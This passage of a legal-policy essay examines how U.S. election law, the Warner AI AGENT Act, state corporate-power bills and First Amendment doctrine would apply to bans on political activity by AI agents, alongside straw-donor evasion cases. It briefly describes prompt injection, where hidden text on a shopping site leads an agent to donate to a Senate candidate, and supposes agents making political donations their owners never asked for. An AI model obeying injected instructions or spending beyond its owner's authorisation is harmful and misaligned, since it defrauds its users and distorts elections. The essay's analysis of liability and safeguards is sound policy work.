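Penalising the copy that sent the money would be pointless, because it may have run for only ten minutes. Penalising the underlying model, for instance by withdrawing it from sale, would punish every other customer who uses it. It would probably be most sensible to treat everything that runs on one owner's instructions and spends from that owner's accounts as a single unit, just as affiliated charities share one lobbying allowance.

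But this test identifies the agent by its owner. If a regulator has to find the owner before it can tell which agent broke the law, it may as well hold the owner responsible.

### Charging the act to the user

Federal election law applies to "persons", which 52 U.S.C. 30101 defines to include individuals, partnerships, committees, associations, corporations, labour organisations and other groups of persons. The definition does not list software, so under this law a donation made by an AI agent counts either as the company's donation or as no one's.

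Ordinary agency law would usually treat an AI system's act as the company's. A principal, someone for whom an agent acts, is responsible for what it authorised, what it led others to think it had authorised, and what it approved afterwards. If an office manager with a company credit card buys a table at a candidate's fundraiser, the company cannot easily disown the purchase. An AI system may not be an agent in the legal sense, because the relationship requires the agent's consent, but a court could reach the same result by treating the system as the company's instrument, like an automatic payment.

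This works well if the chief executive says "Give $500 to Jones," but less well in the running example, where the company told its agent to protect the company's interests and nobody mentioned politics. Under agency law, an agent's authority depends on what it could reasonably have believed the principal wanted. Writing to a legislator about a harmful bill seems to fit the instruction, but making an illegal donation does not, because few companies want to break the law. The more obviously illegal the donation, the more plausibly the company can deny having authorised it.

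Employers generally cannot use this defence when an employee does wrong in the course of the job. Some scholars would hold the people who develop or use AI agents to a similar standard, but no court or agency appears to have decided the point for political spending.

The definition of a contribution creates another gap. Federal law defines it as something a person gives "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election. The company counts as a person and the agent does not, so if only the agent had that purpose, the company could argue that nobody made a contribution, even though a candidate received the money. The FEC might well reject this argument and infer the purpose from the payment itself. Even then, the ban on corporate contributions covers a company's officers only if they consent, and officers who never heard of the donation did not consent to it.

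These gaps give owners a reason to keep their instructions vague. An owner who says "Donate to Jones" is responsible for the donation, but might avoid responsibility by saying "Do whatever it takes, and don't tell me the details" instead. A ban should hold owners responsible for any political spending by their agents, whether or not they asked for it.

That rule would be hard on owners who have done nothing wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine warns about prompt injection, in which an AI agent mistakes outside content, such as text on a web page, for its user's instructions. A dishonest fundraiser could hide instructions on a shopping site, and an agent that went there to buy a birthday present might also give $20 to a Senate candidate.

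Election law already offers a suitable remedy by giving campaign treasurers time to refund contributions that turn out to be illegal. An AI agent's owner could similarly have thirty days after discovering a donation by the agent to report it and ask for the money back. A refund does not help once an ad has run or a legislator has read a letter. In those cases, the owner's liability could depend on whether they took reasonable precautions, such as blocking the agent from buying political ads.

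### The Warner bill

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), introduced in July 2026, would define an AI agent's duties to its user. The bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee and concerns shopping, posting and managing accounts, not election law. A user could appoint an AI agent to act on large online platforms, which would have to admit the agent on the same terms as the user. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, which could also remove the provider from the register.

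The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would give an AI agent duties resembling a trustee's. The agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to keep real-time records of its actions, and it could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission. The draft places these duties, which users could not waive, on the agent, much as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, but it attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider.

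An agent that made a donation its user never wanted would violate these duties, and the records could show how it chose the candidate. But the agent owes these duties to its user, not to the public, so it would not violate them by sending ten thousand letters to Congress if its user wanted them sent.

The draft bill could make a political ban harder to enforce. It would let agents manage "user-generated content" on platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. A social network that large might therefore have to let an agent post political messages wherever the agent's user could.

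Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also does not settle when an agent's act legally binds its user. The bill's duties depend on agents understanding what their users want and on users seeing what their agents do. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that these conditions do not yet exist. They would be especially hard to meet in politics, because an agent that knows a user's shopping habits may still guess wrongly who that user wants to win an election.

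The registry is probably the most useful part to copy. If every agent that could spend money had a registered owner, a campaign could check who owned the agent that made a donation. The draft treats people who run their own agents as providers, so they would have to register too. But someone who runs a downloaded model at home to evade a political ban is unlikely to register.

### When the maker should answer

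Users should not be held responsible for a problem that comes from training. Suppose a developer trained its model to favour lenient AI regulation, and thousands of customers' agents then wrote to legislators arguing for it. No customer would have asked for this, and each would see only a few reasonable-looking letters. The developer is best placed to find and correct the pattern.

A law could require developers to test their AI systems for political leanings and hold them responsible for political acts that customers neither requested nor could reasonably have prevented. It should probably go no further, because a developer held responsible for every customer's campaign leaflet would ban political work in its usage rules.

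Current proposals aimed at AI companies mostly concern the companies' own political spending. In October 2026 Bauer proposed relying on several companies' status as federal contractors. Congress has restricted contractors' political giving since 1940, when a lead sponsor called money from people who profit from government contracts "the greatest source of corruption in American politics today".

The law bars contractors from contributing to parties, committees or candidates, or to anyone "for any political purpose". Bauer calls the ban a prohibition "largely in name only". Corporations already cannot give directly to federal candidates or parties, so the contractor ban mainly affects partnerships, sole proprietors and some limited liability companies. A corporation with government contracts can still set up a PAC. Bauer wants Congress to strengthen the ban to cover AI companies' election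 spending, and thinks the Supreme Court would be reasonably likely to uphold a well-drafted version.

A stronger contractor ban would cover election spending by a developer's own AI agents, because that money would be the developer's. It would not cover a software company that only rented a model and had no government contract. It also would not limit lobbying or change the political leanings of a model that thousands of customers use.

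### Bills about "artificial persons"

The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2766*, from February 2026, would deny "artificial persons" the power to take part in elections or ballot-measure campaigns. The term means corporations and other entities that the law creates, not AI systems, although the bill sounds like a ban on AI in politics. A similar proposal, the Colorado General Assembly's *Limits on Political Spending by Artificial Persons*, defines an artificial person as an entity that owes its existence or limited liability to state law.

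These measures try to avoid regulating speech directly. A state creates corporations and decides their powers, and the Kansas bill would remove political activity from those powers. A corporation's election spending would be void, and it would forfeit its legal privileges, including limited liability, which normally protects shareholders from losing more than they invested. The corporation could recover them by giving up the money involved.

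The Kansas bill died in committee on April 10, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (*HB 2766*, 2026). The idea did better in Montana, although the state's supreme court rejected a first ballot initiative in January because it combined more than one subject. According to the Daily Inter Lake (2026), the court reasoned that a voter might want to limit corporations' election spending but leave their other powers alone.

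The sponsors tried again with a narrower version, Initiative 194, which voters approved on November 3 by 65% to 34%. The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026) reports that opponents sued that night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it. A similar law that Hawaii's legislature passed in May is also being challenged in court.

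The Montana plaintiffs rely heavily on *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that protects corporate election spending. Tom Moore, whose paper helped inspire the initiative, replies that no case has required a state to give corporations the power to spend on politics. One plaintiff, the state Republican Party, is not a corporation but says the law injures it because it often benefits from corporate spending (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). The initiative's sponsors have asked to defend it in court themselves (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*).

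A law like the Kansas bill could close part of the gap left by vague instructions. If the software company had no power to spend on elections, it would matter much less whether anyone had told the agent to donate. But the penalty could be far too harsh. A shop might lose its limited liability because its AI purchasing agent gave a candidate $20. The letter to a legislator and the amendment would remain legal, as they are under the foreign-national ban.

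The argument about withdrawing powers does not extend to AI systems, because a model's ability to write or persuade does not come from the state, as a corporation's legal powers do. The argument would become relevant if a state created a legal form for AI agents, like the Spanish entities that Hernandez Delgado describes. The legislature could then leave out political powers from the start.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

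Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, and in 2024 Utah forbade its government bodies to grant or recognise it. These laws deny AI systems the rights that come with personhood, but they do not forbid the systems to do anything. They may even confirm the gap in election law, because a limit on what "persons" may give does not apply to an AI system if it is not a person.

Ohio's House Bill 469, from 2025, would deny AI personhood and make owners or users responsible for harm that their systems cause. That rule on responsibility is closer to what a political ban needs. But a donation does not harm anyone in the ordinary legal sense, so a ban would still need its own rule on who is responsible for political spending. The legal-actor proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents duties without making them persons, so a state could adopt it without repealing a law that denies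 AI personhood.

### The money that would remain

The Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in AI-industry giving, more than 3,600 times the $50,000 in the running example. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a campaign, and to groups that do not disclose their donors.

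A ban on AI agents would not affect any of this money if people decided to give it, and a ban on companies' spending would stop only part of it. Bauer cites a *Forbes* estimate that ten AI executives who attended a White House meeting had together given $145 million in connection with the midterms. Montana's law exempts individuals and political committees, according to the Secretary of State's *The Montana Plan Act*, so an executive could still give a personal fortune to a super PAC.

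The Campaign Legal Center argues that the donors want to elect candidates who will support their preferred AI policies, and are copying the cryptocurrency industry's approach. If the worry is that AI interests will shape AI law, a ban on agents alone would address the smaller source of influence. It could also increase the industry's advantage, because small groups would lose the cheap lobbying help that Nay hoped AI would give them, while AI companies and their executives could still pay for human lobbyists and super PACs.

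## Would the First Amendment allow such a ban?

Somebody would probably challenge a ban, no matter whom it restricted, under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the right to petition the government. If a state made it illegal for the software company's agent to run its ad against the bill, the agent could claim a right to speak, the company a right to speak through its agent, and viewers a right to see the ad. A court might reject two of these claims and still strike down the ban because of the third.

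### The agent's own claim

American courts have given speech rights to people and the organisations they form, and apparently to nothing else. In 1983 a federal appeals court heard a case about Blackie, a cat in Augusta, Georgia, whose owners collected money from passers-by who wanted to hear him "talk". The court said in a footnote that it would not hear a claim about Blackie's own freedom of speech, because a cat is not a person. A federal judge cited that footnote in 2025 and said the same of a chatbot. Courts usually explain corporations' rights by pointing to the people who make up the corporation, but an AI model is not made up of people.

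In *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI*, a 2026 Stanford Law School podcast episode, the legal scholar Alexander Tsesis argues that America's founders understood free speech as a right of conscious, self-governing human beings. Sunstein's *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) leaves open whether AI as such has constitutional rights. A court would almost certainly reject a claim that present systems have them.

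Tsesis relies both on traits such as consciousness and on the fact of being human. If a later AI system were conscious and had plans that mattered to it, the only reason left to silence it would be that it isn't human, which would be a poor reason to silence anyone.

### Is AI output speech at all?

The company and the viewers have recognised rights, but those rights help them only if the ad counts as speech. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that the output of large AI models almost never counts as speech.

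They start from intention. A black armband at an anti-war protest is speech because the wearer means something by it, while a scrap of black cloth on a factory floor is not. They argue that a model means nothing by what it writes, and that its developer doesn't mean it either, because developers cannot predict a particular answer and generally disclaim them all. Google, for example, tells users that Gemini's suggestions do not represent its views. They also argue that if nobody is speaking, nobody has a right to listen, just as a city may remove a rock from a park even if someone finds a profound message in its shape.

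Atkinson and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on their picture of a model as a kind of parrot, which already looks dated. They would also deny protection to a gorilla that used sign language and knew what it was saying. A more serious limit is that they accept some protection for output that someone has closely directed. A chief executive who read the ad, approved it and put the company's name on it would presumably be speaking in the ordinary way, like a politician who reads out a speechwriter's words, so their argument applies best to an ad that nobody at the company had seen.

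Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks it obvious that words strung together are speech, and that a court can only ask whose speech they are. Sunstein focuses on the audience and concludes that the government may not ban AI output because of the viewpoint it expresses. By his reasoning, a law could not even require a Magic 8 Ball, the fortune-telling toy, to answer "yes" when asked if a political opinion is correct. No court has settled, however, whether people have a right to hear from an AI.

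Atkinson and colleagues find that example nonsensical. But Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, gives a more realistic one by asking whether a state could forbid ChatGPT to criticise its governor. If AI output were not speech, the First Amendment would not prevent such a law.

Few judges would be comfortable with that result, and a 1992 Supreme Court decision gives them a way to avoid it. The Court reasoned that a government may ban libel, which the First Amendment does not protect, but may not ban only libel that criticises the government. A court could treat AI output similarly, so that a state could regulate it for safety but could not silence one side of an argument.

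A ban on all political activity by AI agents would avoid the worst of this problem because it would not take sides. But it would still single out politics as a subject, and courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out a subject. Tsesis fears this outcome because strict scrutiny could also block laws on labels, safety testing and election deepfakes.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

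Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, considered the question in 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Google and Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son became obsessed with a chatbot modelled on the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen and killed himself.

Character Technologies asked Conway to dismiss the case. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company relied on Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers". It argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' words even if the chatbots had no right to speak.

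Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller the Supreme Court had once allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not sell to. But she found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that they were "at this stage". She let most of Garcia's claims go ahead.

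Goldman points out that the company did not make what may have been its best argument, its own right to publish. It had a reason to avoid that argument, since claiming to publish a chatbot's words may make it harder to deny responsibility for them in a defamation case. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged an immediate appeal, arguing that the first rulings on a new medium have lasting effects. The appeals court never reviewed the decision, because the case settled in January 2026, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*.

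A trial judge's refusal to decide a question early in a case is weak authority for either side. The part of the ruling that the company won is more useful for assessing a political ban. If other courts follow it, an AI company could challenge the ban on behalf of its users without claiming that it or its model was the speaker.

### The company's claim

The software company's own claim would begin with *Citizens United* (2010). Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable television during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from using their own funds for such broadcasts or for independent expenditures. The Supreme Court struck down both bans, five to four. The majority held that the government generally may not suppress political speech based on who is speaking, reasoning in part that voters are entitled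 to hear from corporations and judge for themselves.

The majority did not rule out two of the three models. It distinguished the Hatch Act as a rule that lets the government do its own work, and it did not decide whether Congress may limit foreign influence. The opinion offers no obvious basis for allowing a rule against American companies that use software.

A state could answer that its ban does not silence the company, which could buy the same ad as long as an employee made the decision. This is the state's best argument, because the burden is small for a company with a marketing department. The burden is larger for a tenants' group with no staff, which may have nobody but the AI to plan its ads.

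Courts also protect the means of speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that only a few large newspapers had to pay, even though the tax did not forbid printing. Courts would be similarly suspicious of a law that let people use AI agents for everything except politics.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett has suggested a limit to the company's claim. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms remove and rank posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts by its own standards. Barrett agreed, but in a concurrence she considered owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts are hateful. In that case, perhaps no human being with First Amendment rights would have made an expressive choice.

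The software company's instruction to protect its interests is vaguer still. Under Barrett's approach, the company's First Amendment claim would be strong if the chief executive had ordered the ad and weak if nobody at the company knew about it. This would partly offset owners' incentive to keep their instructions vague, because an owner who denied responsibility for an ad by saying the agent had acted alone would have trouble claiming it as the company's speech.

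Barrett also asked whether a platform might lose First Amendment protection if its foreign executives made the decisions and its American staff only carried them out, since foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights. A court could ask a similar question about an American company whose agent ran on a foreign developer's model, especially if the developer had trained political leanings into it. But Barrett did not answer the question, and no other justice joined the concurrence. Conway relied on it in *Garcia*, which FIRE and Goldman both criticised.

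### The audience's claim

In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold back "communist political propaganda" that arrived unsealed from abroad. The addressee would be sent a card and had to return it to get the item. Corliss Lamont, an American who published pamphlets, sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law, reasoning that many people, such as schoolteachers without tenure, would be afraid to tell the government that they wanted such material. The decision rested on Lamont's right to receive the magazine, so the Court did not need to decide whether its Chinese publisher had any rights.

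Before the case arose, abolitionists had fought for the public's right to receive their pamphlets by post, the historian Anne Twitty says in the Stanford podcast. She suggests that defenders of AI speech could borrow their argument. Tsesis replies that the First Amendment is mainly meant to protect human expression and self-government.

*Lamont* would be a serious problem for a state that made people register before receiving political messages from AI agents. It is less clear whether *Lamont* would defeat a ban on the agents' spending. *Bluman*, which upheld the ban on foreigners' election spending, did not discuss the audience's rights. Martin (2026) considers this a major shortcoming in *Regulating Foreign Political Advocacy*.

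Martin writes about foreign-funded issue advocacy, which federal law allows. Americans have a right to hear it, so any restriction burdens them. The government's interest in keeping self-government in American hands probably covers issue ads too, because many of them aim to influence votes. But voters also govern themselves better when they know what people abroad think, particularly about trade or war. Martin therefore concludes that legislatures may restrict foreign issue advocacy but should not ban it, and recommends dollar limits and disclosure.

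Martin tested whether voters want this information by showing each of 1,568 American adults one imaginary political ad with either a foreign or a domestic sponsor. A sizable number placed at least moderate value on the foreign-funded ads, and respondents on average rated them about as highly as the domestic ones. Martin designed all the ads to be factual and informative, so we can infer little from the result about how people value propaganda.

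Much of this reasoning would also apply to AI agents. Voters may learn something from an ad whether or not a person chose to run it. But a foreigner can tell Americans things that few of their neighbours know, while an American company's agent mostly says what the company could say itself. Viewers would lose less if the law required a human to approve the ad first, and more if the agent had found an argument that nobody at the company would have thought of.

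The audience's right to receive speech is not absolute. Martin reads the Supreme Court's 2025 TikTok decision as accepting that the federal law against the app affected users' exercise of that right, but the Court upheld the law on national security grounds.

### The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling

On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its candidates, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*. The vote was six to three, and Kavanaugh, who also wrote *Bluman*, wrote the opinion. The decision makes most restrictions on campaign money harder to defend.

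According to the majority, the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent corruption, meaning the trade of money for official acts, or its appearance. Congress may not act because some donors have too much influence, because there is too much money in politics, or to even out the influence of different groups. The government needs evidence, and if states without a particular restriction have seen no corruption as a result, that counts heavily against the restriction. Even for contributions, where the test is somewhat more lenient, a limit must be necessary and narrowly tailored.

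Several common arguments for keeping AI agents out of politics would fail this test as reasons to limit campaign spending, including that agents could flood a campaign with cheap messages and that they would give more influence to whoever owned the most computers. The test would allow a law against an agent offering a legislator $5,000 for a vote, but bribery law already forbids that trade, and Sunstein notes that bribery is unprotected when it comes from AI. No state appears to bar AI agents from contributing, so a court could also ask for proof that their contributions had bought official favours.

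Defenders of the party limits argued that milder rules were nearly impossible to enforce. The Supreme Court answered that weak enforcement does not justify a broader restriction on speech, so a state could not easily defend a total ban on AI spending by pointing out that the FEC cannot meet.

The ban on foreign money probably survives the ruling as a rule about who belongs to the political community. Read literally, the ruling conflicts with *Bluman*, which rested on self-government and not on corruption. But the majority did not mention *Bluman*, and the case concerned American parties and candidates, whose membership of that community nobody doubted. A state defending an AI ban on the same ground would have to persuade judges that an AI agent is an outsider even when its owner is an American, or else prove corruption.

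### How far the three justifications carry over

The first of these tasks looks difficult because the precedents behind *Bluman*, as Martin points out, mainly concerned foreigners who wanted government jobs, such as police officer or probation officer. Those precedents would give a state good support for barring AI agents from deciding who goes back to prison, but weaker support for barring them from arguing about prisons.

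The charity rules raise the doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions*, under which the government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it need not offer the benefit at all. In a 1972 case, a Texas public college had declined to renew a professor's contract after he publicly criticised its governing board. The Supreme Court held that he could sue even though he had no right to the job, because the college could not refuse renewal to punish him for his speech.

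Nearly every grant comes with conditions, so in 2013 the Court distinguished conditions that define what public money pays for from conditions that control what the recipient says outside the programme. Congress had required groups receiving federal money for AIDS work abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement because it went beyond the AIDS work and required the groups to profess the policy as their own belief.

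It also matters whether a group under a speech restriction can still speak using other money. The Court upheld the limit on charities' lobbying in *Regan* partly because a charity could lobby through a separate organisation. In 1984 it struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that took federal grants, because even a station that got only 1% of its income from the grants could not use private money to editorialise.

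The government could therefore ban political campaigning on computers it lent to developers. It would probably lose a First Amendment challenge if it used the loan, or an operating licence, to control a finished model's output to private users.

The government's justification as an employer is strongest where it runs the AI agent itself. A benefits agency can order its chatbot not to endorse candidates, because the chatbot has no speech rights and the agency is deciding what to say in its own name. The agency therefore doesn't need the reasoning of *Letter Carriers*, which balanced the government's interests against those of human employees.

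People who work for the government have more protection. In 1989 Congress barred federal employees from accepting payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their jobs. The employees who sued included a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion and a microbiologist who reviewed dance performances. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (*NTEU*, 1995), the Supreme Court ruled for them and for most other rank-and-file employees of the executive branch. It held that the government needs a stronger reason to discourage speech by a huge group in advance than to discipline one employee for something already said. It also considered the harm to the public, who would not hear what the employees had to say.

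*NTEU* would make it hard for Congress to stop federal employees from using AI agents for politics at home. The Hatch Act lets a Treasury accountant knock on doors for a candidate on Saturday, and Congress would need a good reason to forbid her to plan her route with an AI agent on her own account. The decision would also weigh against a rule that barred all of a supplier's private customers from using its model for politics because one agency had bought it. Such a rule would restrict the speech of many people in advance, most of whom would have no connection to the agency.

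### Six bans in order of constitutional risk

Suppose a state banned each of the first six acts when a private company's AI agent chose to do it without a person's approval. The bans are listed below from most to least likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. This ranking is an inference from cases about people and organisations, because no court appears to have reviewed such a law.

1. **The donation (act 1).** Courts review limits on contributions more leniently than limits on spending. Federal law already bars corporations from contributing to federal candidates, and where state law allows such a gift, an employee could still approve it. The state would need some evidence of a link to corruption.
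2. **Advice to a political committee (act 6).** Valuable advice that an AI company gives away for free resembles a contribution, which the state may limit. A ban on an agent that the committee pays for itself would be much weaker. The Supreme Court has now treated the joint planning of ads, timing and audiences by a party and its candidates as part of their protected activity, and such a ban would interfere with that planning.
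3. **The amendment (act 5).** Nobody has a constitutional right to make a legislature read a draft, let alone adopt it, so a chamber could refuse AI-written text under its own rules. A law that fined the company for sending the draft would be much harder to defend, because it would restrict the right to petition.
4. **The ad for a candidate (act 2).** *Bluman* shows that the government may exclude some speakers from this activity. *Citizens United* protects an American company's right to engage in it.
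5. **The letter to a legislator (act 4).** This is a petition to the government in its plainest form, and *Bluman* warned against using its holding to support bans on lobbying. The state also has a milder option, because the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for paid lobbyists in 1954.
6. **The issue ad (act 3).** It combines the company's right to discuss policy with the public's right to hear the discussion. No candidate receives anything, so the argument about corruption hardly applies.

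The top and bottom of this list are fairly secure, but the middle is disputable. The ad for a candidate could move furthest. If judges saw an AI agent as an outsider like Bluman, a ban on the ad might survive almost as easily as a ban on the donation. If they saw the agent as the company's tool, the ad would belong at the bottom with the issue ad.

The legislative amendment would move to the top of the ranking if the state wrote its rule for the legislature's own staff and committees instead of for the company. A ban on donations would be riskier if it also covered a person who told an AI agent to send $100 of her own money to a candidate. She would have chosen the candidate and the amount, and it is hard to see how making her fill in the form herself would prevent corruption.

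Atkinson and colleagues would reject most of this ranking. If output that nobody has directed is not speech, a state could ban the letter, the amendment and both ads about as easily as it bans spam. The company could regain First Amendment protection by having an employee read and approve each message, and the courts would have to decide how much review is enough for that protection.

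## How have people got round these bans?

People have found ways round all three sets of rules. Evasion of the foreign-national rules is the best documented, because it usually involves moving money, which leaves bank records.

### Straw donors

A foreigner who is barred from giving to a candidate can try to get round the ban by passing the money to someone who is allowed to give. Congress tried to close this route with 52 U.S.C. 30122, which bans *conduit contributions*, also called straw donations, in which one person supplies the money and another gives it in their own name. The ban covers the person who supplies the money, the straw donor who knowingly lets their name be used, and any campaign that knowingly accepts the gift. It applies to Americans too, because they could otherwise use straw donors to get round the limits on how much one person may give. If the dentist from the earlier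 example has already given a Senate candidate the legal maximum, she may not give her receptionist $1,000 to donate in his own name.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* of Prakazrel "Pras" Michel, a member of the hip-hop group the Fugees, describes such a scheme. In 2012 Low Taek Jho, a Malaysian financier, wanted access to President Obama, who was running for re-election. Low sent Michel about $21.6 million from shell companies in the British Virgin Islands. Michel paid about 20 friends and associates, who passed some $865,000 to a committee raising money for Obama's campaign. Michel also gave a super PAC about $1.1 million, in his own name and that of a company he owned, so less than a tenth of Low's money reached a political committee.

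It did buy some access. Low flew from Singapore to Miami for a fundraiser and was refused entry shortly before it began, but that September his father sat next to the president at another one in Washington. Michel replied "Okay" when a woman who had already received $40,000 from him said that she was worried about the legality of the arrangement and would not donate.

Much of the indictment consists of dated bank transfers. One company's account held about $65 when Low's first $1 million arrived. Three days later Michel had $150,000 of it moved to a personal account that held about $1,343, and the same day he wrote the committee a cheque for $40,000. Because both accounts were nearly empty before these transfers, it would be hard to argue that he had given his own money.

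But the committee's public reports listed each gift under an American's name, so nothing seemed wrong until somebody checked the accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Entertainer Convicted of Engaging in Foreign Influence Campaign*, the department's inspector general uncovered Michel's activities in 2017, five years after the donations. By then Michel was secretly lobbying the government to drop its investigation of Low, whom it suspected of embezzling from a Malaysian state investment company.

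A jury convicted Michel on ten counts in April 2023. In November 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison and three years of supervised release, and he had to forfeit nearly $65 million. According to *Pras Michel sentenced to 14 years in prison* (2025), a summary by the law firm Willkie, the 14-year terms were for tampering with witnesses, causing false reports to the FEC and acting as an unregistered foreign agent. His sentence for conspiring to make foreign contributions was shorter, so the court punished the concealment more heavily than the gifts. Michel entered prison on April 30, 2026, and is appealing (TheGrio, *Fugees rapper Pras Michel reports to federal prison to begin 14-year sentence*, 2026).

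Lev Parnas and Igor Fruman, two associates of Donald Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani, ran a smaller scheme in 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lev Parnas Sentenced* describes how Andrey Muraviev, a Russian businessman, agreed to wire them $1 million for donations to politicians who might help the group get cannabis licences. The money passed through several bank accounts, including one that Fruman's brother controlled, and Parnas and Fruman then donated in their own names. According to Law & Crime, prosecutors told the court that about $150,000 of the money reached candidates.

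Public filings had already drawn attention to Parnas and Fruman. In July 2018 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC about a $325,000 gift to a pro-Trump super PAC in the name of a company the two men had recently set up. Fruman pleaded guilty to soliciting a foreign contribution and received a year and a day in prison. Parnas received 20 months for this and other crimes, including wire fraud.

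Prosecutors had also charged Muraviev, but Courthouse News reported that he was thought to be in Russia. Low was still a fugitive when the jury convicted Michel. The middlemen in both cases went to prison, but prosecutors could not reach the foreigners who had supplied the money.

### An American company with foreign owners

An American company controlled by a foreigner can give to a super PAC in its own name as long as no foreign national takes part in the decision, so the foreigner may not need a straw donor.

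During the 2016 presidential race, American Pacific International Capital gave $1.3 million to Right to Rise USA, a super PAC supporting Jeb Bush. Two Chinese citizens, Gordon Tang and Huaidan Chen, controlled the company, which was incorporated in California. Bush's brother Neil sat on its board with them, and the gifts came about through him, according to Law & Crime.

The FEC's *Conciliation Agreement* with the company treats the two contributions as illegal because of what Tang had communicated about them beforehand. It also finds that Wilson Chen, an American citizen, substantially assisted in making them. The company's side paid a $550,000 penalty, and the super PAC and its lawyer paid $390,000.

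Together these fines were the third-largest penalty the FEC had ever imposed, according to The Intercept's *Intercept Investigation Leads to Record Fines Over Foreign Campaign Contributions* (2019), but they came to less than the illegal contributions. If the FEC had found that the violations were knowing and willful, it could have sought a penalty from the company's side alone of up to twice the amount given.

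Bank records would have been much less useful here than in Michel's case, because a payment from a Californian company to an American super PAC looks ordinary. The illegal part was the owners' involvement, and investigators can usually learn of that only from emails or participants. The Intercept reported on the gifts in 2016, and the Campaign Legal Center then filed a complaint. Weintraub, then the FEC's chair, called the investigation that followed "all-too-rare" in *Statement of Reasons of Chair Ellen L. Weintraub*.

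### Gifts that pass through nonprofits

Super PACs must name their donors, but advocacy groups organised under section 501(c)(4) generally do not have to. If a donor gives to an advocacy group and the group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's public report may show only the group's name.

Weissman (2026), in *Written Testimony of Robert Weissman*, cites an estimate that spending from undisclosed sources reached $1.9 billion in the 2024 federal elections, including $1.3 billion that advocacy groups and shell companies transferred to super PACs. Weissman is co-president of Public Citizen, which wants these donors disclosed. He says the money supported both parties and that nobody knows how much of it was foreign.

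Passing a foreigner's contribution through intermediaries is already illegal. A political consultant once offered to pass $2 million from a foreign donor to a super PAC through his own company and two nonprofits. The consultant was talking to undercover reporters from the British newspaper The Telegraph, and the donor did not exist. The *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), a Democratic bill in the U.S. Senate, cites the case in its findings and notes that the offer came to light only because of the newspaper's article and video. The FEC settled the case in 2021 after finding reason to believe that the consultant had broken the law knowingly and willfully.

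The law is more lenient when a foreign donor doesn't ask for any of the money to be spent on elections. The best-known example is Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire whose organisations have made large grants to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a progressive advocacy group. According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9771, Stopping Foreign Influence in Elections Act of 2026* (2026), the fund gave nearly $24 million to PACs in the 2024 election cycle.

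The $24 million is what the fund gave to PACs, not what Wyss gave. The fund is a separate organisation with other donors, although the committee's summary describes it as Wyss's own. Wyss's representatives have said that his organisations' money does not pay for political campaigning. The committee argues that this makes little difference because money is fungible. If a foreign grant pays for a group's research and rent, the group can send more of its American donors' money to super PACs.

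Both claims could well be true. An accountant could show that every dollar from Wyss went to something other than elections, but the fund might still have spent less on elections without him. Bank records could prove where Low's money went in Michel's case, but they can't show what the fund would have done without a grant.

### Two bills aimed at the nonprofit route

H.R. 9771, sponsored by Representative Nicole Malliotakis, avoids the problem by applying regardless of where the foreign money went. Large tax-exempt organisations that took money from foreign nationals and then gave to a political committee or a 501(c)(4) group would pay a penalty of twice what they gave. The bill would also tax contributions by any tax-exempt organisation that had accepted a foreign gift in the previous two years.

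Suppose a nonprofit accepts $1,000 from a Canadian and later that year gives $10,000 to a PAC. It would owe $10,000 in tax on that contribution and $20,000 on a second of the same size. A third would cost another $20,000, and the nonprofit would lose its tax exemption for two years. The government would not have to prove any connection between the Canadian and the PAC, which makes the rule easy to apply. But the rule could also punish a group whose one foreign donor only wanted to pay for a library.

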